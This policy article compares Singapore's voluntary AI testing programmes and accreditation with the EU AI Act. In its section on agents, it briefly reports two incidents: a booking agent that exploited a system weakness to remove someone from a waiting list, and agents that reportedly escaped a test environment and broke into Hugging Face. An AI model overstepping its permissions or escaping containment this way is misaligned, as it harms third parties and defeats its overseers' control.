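Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Standard benchmarks were of little use for most risks because they don't cover specifics such as one bank's internal policies. Some organisations had old records, but experts with little spare time had to label them first. Others used a language model to generate realistic questions.

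Deciding what counts as a good answer was also hard. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS told the AI Verify Foundation that "running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part." A common measure called faithfulness checks a chatbot's answer against the documents it was given. It can mean that the documents support the answer, or merely that they don't contradict it. An answer that invents a fee waiver the documents never mention would fail under the first meaning but pass under the second.

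Most testers used another language model to judge the answers, since people can't read thousands of them. The judge can also make mistakes, and its reasoning is hard to audit. Leigh Bates of PwC warned in the pilot report that a judge might be biased if it came from the same family as the model being tested, although PwC had not seen this happen in its own work. As a precaution, experts usually marked a sample of the answers and compared their marks with the judge's. This is cheaper than having experts mark every answer, but a firm still has to pay them for the sample.

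### From the sandbox to accredited testers

IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The Foundation introduces deployers to testers. Each deployer and tester agree their own terms, finish the tests within three months and publish a case study. Regulators may observe, but a participant can exclude them, and a regulator that takes part does not promise that the application complies with its rules.

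*Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (AI Verify Foundation, 2026) reported that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026, a total that seems to include the pilot's 17. The 13 newest cases included a chatbot that gives children emotional support and another that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses. In a third, the Malaysian company Fourtitude had to adapt a customer-service chatbot's safeguards to local sensitivities about religion, race, politics and royalty. The Foundation concluded that firms can't simply copy safeguards from one application to another.

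The sample of thirty is small, and all of the firms volunteered. A company with something to hide would be unlikely to apply, because the programme ends in a published case study.

Deployers outside the sandbox must find their own tester, and most can't tell a good one from a bad one. To help them, Josephine Teo, the minister, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) on 18 May 2026. The Foundation assesses a testing firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity for free. On 14 October it accredited the first five firms, AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). All five had taken part in the 2025 pilot.

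Accreditation lasts a year and covers only particular kinds of testing. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that an accredited firm may not be able to test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accreditation applies to the tester, not the system. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page warns that a test by an accredited firm does not guarantee safety, and that the deployer remains responsible for any risk it accepts.

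Two accredited firms could still test the same chatbot in different ways and reach different conclusions. A shared standard would make this less likely. Singapore proposed one to ISO and IEC in April 2026, covering benchmarks and red-teaming, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). IMDA had already published a document matching AI Verify's checks for generative AI to the equivalent American guidance, so that firms working in both countries could avoid some duplicate work. He Ruimin called for this sort of interoperability in 2024, though there is no public record of his part in either project.

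### "Nutrition labels" for the public

Accredited testers are useful to companies, but people who use chatbots at home will probably never see a test report. On 20 May 2026, Teo told Reuters that Singapore was in talks with technology companies about "nutrition labels" for consumer applications with AI features. The labels would set out intended uses and limitations. "We may start with a voluntary framework", Teo said, and the government would see how well the labels worked before deciding on the next step (*Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026).

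The first result came on 20 July, when Teo launched voluntary transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots. CNA's *Singapore launches 'nutrition label' guidelines for GenAI chatbots* (2026) linked them to the earlier idea. Providers should put the main facts in one place, in plain language: what the chatbot can and can't do, how the provider keeps it safe and reliable, what happens to users' data, and where to report a problem. Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) reported that Google, Meta, the banks DBS and OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe said they intended to use the guidelines as a reference over the following year, which is a fairly weak commitment.

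The chatbot card mostly describes practices, whereas a food label gives the grams of sugar. A parent who reads that a company tests for harmful content still doesn't know how often such content gets through. Even a good label may not change what people do. On 5 May, Cassandra Lee, a member of parliament, asked how labels would influence young users in particular, and whether the government would also make safeguards such as age checks compulsory (MDDI, 2026).

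### What tests cannot yet establish

Testing can miss rare failures. If an application fails at random in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests will reveal at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 tests, roughly the scale of most tests in the pilot, a tester has a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 100 uses, but only a 3% chance of catching one that occurs once in 10,000. An application with the rarer fault would fail about ten times a month if it handled 100,000 conversations in that time.

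Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, wrote in the pilot report that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. By the formula, 10,000 prompts give only about 63% confidence, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. The higher number strengthens his conclusion that testers can't rely on brute force. They can instead use red-teaming or simulated customers to look for faults where they expect them. This finds more faults per test, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter them.

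A test result also applies to only one version of a system in one setting. The developer may update the underlying model, the deployer may connect the system to new data, and customers may start asking about things nobody tested. AI TAP's assessments don't cover later changes, so a deployer that wants current evidence has to keep paying for tests.

Researchers treat these problems as open. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, produced by a conference in Singapore in April 2025, lists three areas that need more research, which are assessing risks, developing safe systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Companies in Singapore already sell risk assessment as a service. That may be reasonable, since the hospital's test was useful though incomplete, but customers should not mistake a clean report for a settled scientific measurement.

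The 2026 version of the Consensus was due in the second half of the year. *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reports that the new version was to add a fourth part on making society more resilient to AI failures and misuse, along with methods for managing the risks of agents. Adding resilience makes sense if no test will catch every failure.

Agents are harder to test because testers must check the steps as well as the result. Ng gave the example of an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only for a booking could have counted this as a success, just as a test of the hospital's final advice would have missed the wrong facts. With IMDA's new starter kit for agents, released on 14 October 2026, testers therefore examine which tools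 an agent used, what information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions. More than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, advised on the kit.

Testing can also be dangerous. As Chee recounts, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Before testing a capable agent, the tester has to make sure it can't escape, which isn't a concern with loan models.

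## Singapore's voluntary approach compared with the EU AI Act

No AI law in Singapore requires companies to test their AI systems. The EU AI Act will soon require developers to show that a high-risk system meets legal requirements before they sell it, and regulators can already fine firms that break other parts of the Act.

### The EU's case for binding rules

The European Commission, the EU's executive, justifies the Act mainly on the grounds that AI decisions are hard to inspect. People often can't find out why a system reached a decision, so someone who misses out on a job or a public benefit may never learn whether they were treated fairly. Existing law offers some protection, but the Commission says "it is insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". BEUC, a European consumer organisation, similarly argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision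 making* (2026) that people can't challenge a mistaken or discriminatory decision without some insight into how it was made.

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page also argues that separate national laws would split the EU's market, and that people and companies will buy more AI if they trust it.

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams, judging loan applications and screening job applicants, are legal but subject to strict requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure rules. The Act adds no new rules for most other AI, such as spam filters.

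The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Their developers must document the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the EU presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack.

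The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For most other breaches, it is €15 million or 3%.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them by 16 months with an amending law known as the digital omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

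| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Eight of the nine bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
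| High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |

A regulator can therefore fine a company today for passing off a chatbot as a person, but can't yet use the Act's high-risk rules against a biased hiring tool.

The omnibus also clarified an exemption for high-risk systems put on the market before the start date. Developers can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until they significantly change its design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside those rules for years, although developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. How long a system stays exempt depends largely on what regulators count as a significant change, because most software changes often.

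### The ministers' case for caution

Singapore's ministers don't oppose legislation as such. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) accepted that effective guardrails would very often mean standards, regulations and laws. She objected to badly targeted ones, which might slow innovation or, worse, mean that "we have given a false promise to our citizens" by letting them believe they are protected when they are not.

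The EU's timetable partly supports this argument, because the Act has listed hiring as a high-risk use since 2024 and applicants still don't have the protection. But a voluntary label or a test report can also make people feel safer than they are. The risk of a false promise is a reason to check whether any measure works, and it doesn't favour guidance over law.

Teo's comparison of AI with furniture points towards firmer rules. A family that buys a sofa from IKEA can rely on the shop to have tested it, perhaps with 25,000 jumps. People who use AI cannot set safety conditions themselves, she said, so policymakers have to work out where requirements should be mandatory and where industry could act together instead. She also mentioned insurance schemes and better incentives for developers, and acknowledged that there was "no easy landing point just yet".

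At Davos in 2025, an interviewer suggested to Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, that Singapore was "pretty relaxed" about AI. Gan replied that it had "an elaborate code of conduct" and combined light regulation with careful "guidance and guardrails". Because the code is voluntary, this is something like a middle course between the EU's approach and having no policy at all. The ministers, not He Ruimin, made these arguments about legislation.

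### The binding laws Singapore already has

Singapore has several laws that apply to AI without being general AI laws. In October 2024 Parliament banned realistic deepfakes of candidates during election periods, and the ban applied at the May 2025 general election. The Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 limits how firms collect and use personal data, including in AI systems. Firms that break it can be fined up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

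Parliament also passed a law on online harms, the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, in November 2025. Explaining last year's new duties for online services, Teo said the services had always maintained that they were not responsible for creating abusive AI images. The government accepted that, but decided that services must remove such an image once someone notifies them of it. The commission that handles complaints was due to open in the first half of 2026.

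The Workplace Fairness Act, which Parliament passed in January 2025, prohibits employers from discriminating on grounds such as age, sex, race and disability. It is not yet in force, and the government planned to start it by the end of 2027. Banks operate under binding licences and statutes.

Most of these laws apply to a particular harm or sector. None requires a developer to test a model before releasing it.

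### A hiring tool under both systems

Suppose a chain of shops in Paris and another in Singapore buy the same AI tool. It scores 2,000 job applicants from their CVs and shows recruiters the top 50. The recruiters can look further down the list but rarely do.

In the EU this tool would be high-risk. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that the European Commission's draft examples cover ranking tools even where recruiters can override the result, because the scores are a main input to the decision. A tool that only schedules interviews would be exempt.

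The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the employer's duties, and its *Article 86* page covers the applicant's right to an explanation. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that the applicant can also complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The table compares these rules with Singapore's.

| | EU, from December 2027 | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
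| Developer | Must manage risks, use representative data, document the tool, assess whether it complies and register it in a public database | Guidance recommends testing the tool, for example with AI Verify, and telling the employer about its limits |
| Employer | Must appoint a trained person with authority to oversee the tool, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about it | Must follow data protection law. Guidance recommends deciding how closely people should supervise the tool and explaining its role |
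| Rejected applicant | Can demand an explanation from the employer and complain to the authority | Can complain to the national fair-employment body, and bring a discrimination claim once the Workplace Fairness Act starts |

The developer's position is similar in some respects under the two systems. According to the omnibus, biometric systems are the only listed high-risk use that currently involves an outside assessment body. An EU developer of a hiring tool therefore checks its own compliance. A Singapore employer that pays an accredited tester could get a more independent check than EU law requires. However, the EU developer risks a fine if its assessment is wrong, and regulators can demand the documents.

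The difference is much larger for the applicant. She might have spent two years at home with a child and been ranked 900th by the tool because of the gap in her CV. In Paris, from December 2027, the employer would have to tell her about the tool and, if she asked, explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The AI Act would not give her the job or any damages, but she could use the explanation as evidence in a claim under discrimination law. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that the right to an explanation may have limited effect in practice, partly because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent one.

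She probably can't use the new right yet. The omnibus did not postpone the article on explanations itself, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

In Singapore, she might never learn that a tool had ranked her. Data protection law lets people ask for their personal data, but it exempts opinions kept solely to judge someone's suitability for a job, which may well include the score. The Workplace Fairness Act covers decisions made because of a characteristic such as sex or caregiving responsibilities. It doesn't cover indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral, such as a penalty for career gaps, puts one group at a disadvantage. In this example, the EU's system is clearly better for the applicant, provided that the rules start on time and the tool isn't exempt because of its age.

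### Writing rules before anyone can measure the risks

The postponement is the best evidence supporting Singapore's preference for testing first. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but leaves the details to technical standards. European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, and many national authorities were also late. A developer can hardly prove that a hiring tool is accurate enough while experts are still deciding how to measure accuracy. The EU legislated first, which committed it to a timetable that the technical work could not meet.

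However, several of the duties in the hiring example involve no measurement. Singapore could already require employers to tell applicants about a tool, keep its logs and appoint someone to oversee it, without waiting for a benchmark.

Bans also depend less on measurement. The newest EU ban covers apps designed to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and its developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Courts and regulators must decide what is adequate, and tests will help them. So the lack of good tests is a poor reason to delay disclosure or narrow bans, though it is a reason to delay detailed performance requirements.

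### Whether firms comply without penalties

There is no good count of how many firms follow Singapore's frameworks, so some of the more useful evidence on uptake comes from the EU's own voluntary schemes. The Commission invited companies to start meeting the Act's requirements early through the AI Pact. More than 3,000 organisations expressed interest, but only about 230 companies signed the pledges.

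Uptake was much higher for the voluntary code of practice on general-purpose models, which helps developers show that they meet duties already in the Act. Most of the relevant developers of the most advanced models have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The two schemes aren't directly comparable, since there are few such developers and regulators watch them closely. Still, the pattern fits the expectation that companies take guidance more seriously when they can be fined for breaching the duties it covers.

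Singapore's law on online harms suggests the same, since the government required the removal of abusive images rather than recommending it. Voluntary guidance is more promising where a company gains from following it, for instance when a hospital or bank will buy only a tested product. The rejected job applicant isn't the tool's customer, so its developer has much less reason to act in her interests.

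It is too early to tell how well the EU's penalties work. Enforcement of the disclosure rules and the rules for developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026.

### Public trust

Both governments say they want the public to trust AI, but expect to earn that trust differently. The Commission expects enforceable rights to increase demand for AI. Teo wants users to have "assurance of safety" so they don't have to think about whether anyone ran the proper tests. She admitted that Singapore was "not there yet".

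Neither explanation comes with survey evidence that the chosen method raises trust. For years, international polls have found people in Singapore more optimistic about AI than people in most of Europe, but this doesn't show that voluntary testing works better than law. The difference existed before most of the AI Act applied, and it may reflect confidence in Singapore's government or greater enthusiasm for technology.

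A fairer test would compare people's willingness to accept the same hiring tool with an independent test report, with a legal right to an explanation, or with neither. It should also check whether their trust was justified, since people can trust a bad system.

### The options of a small state

The AI Act applies to foreign firms that sell AI in the EU, and most large developers will accept a good deal of regulation to keep access to a market of about 450 million people. Singapore has about six million. If it imposed costly rules on developers, some might release their products elsewhere first.

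Teo compares Singapore's position in AI with its position in aviation. Singapore makes neither Boeing nor Airbus aircraft, but it can't run a busy airport without taking an interest in how others build and maintain them. The comparison supports her case for working on international safety standards. It also shows that a small country can regulate heavily, because aviation has many binding rules and Singapore has prospered under them.

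Singapore's small size limits what it can demand of foreign developers much more than what it can demand of local deployers. A supermarket that serves shoppers in Singapore has to operate there, so it can't avoid the country's employment law by moving abroad. The central bank already uses this kind of influence by holding banks accountable for AI they buy from others. South Korea, which also depends heavily on trade, has passed a general AI law, although it is far larger than Singapore. A Singapore developer that sells a hiring tool in Europe will have to comply with the EU's rules whatever Singapore requires.

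Manoj Harjani, a policy researcher in Singapore, doubts that the country can stay relaxed about regulation. In *Where Is Singapore’s AI Regulation Headed?*, he credits Singapore with practical work on testing but says it is unclear whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines are enough. The country has to keep access to both American and Chinese technology while the United States and China close themselves off from each other. It also faces worries about jobs at home, where the bank DBS announced in 2025 that it would cut some 4,000 temporary and contract roles over three years. Harjani also thinks deliberate attacks on AI systems, such as tricking a self-driving car, get too little attention compared with accidental bias.

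In a response published in *Issues in Science and Technology*'s *A Difficult Act to Maintain* (2025), the director of Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law went further, describing the light touch as "itself a political and economic settlement" that makes it easier for capital and technology to flow through Singapore. The director suggested that sector-based "hardening" of the rules might be in order as companies deploy AI on an industrial scale. The director also argued that the idea that innovation needs protection from government is bad history, because decades of public investment helped to build the AI industry. Public investment did help, but a government can pay for an industry's early research and still regulate it badly later. The suggestion of firmer sector rules is more persuasive because Singapore's influence is limited, and the state would concentrate on the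 banks, hospitals and employers that it already supervises.

The government does not appear to have replied directly to either article. The central bank's guidelines of October 2026 are a step towards what the response recommended, but they are not law.

### How the two sides have moved

The EU has become more flexible since 2024. The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties and replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning. It also extended simplified paperwork to more medium-sized companies and gave more firms access to supervised trials, including a new EU-level scheme. The Commission plans to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate AI models, the kind of testing that Singapore put first, and expects this capacity to be operational by 2027.

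The same omnibus also added the ban on AI-generated sexual images and strengthened the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, so the EU has not simply retreated.

Singapore has added legal duties for particular harms, such as election deepfakes and abusive images. In 2026 the government also promised to assess whether Singapore needs a general AI law, going further than Gan had at Davos a year earlier.
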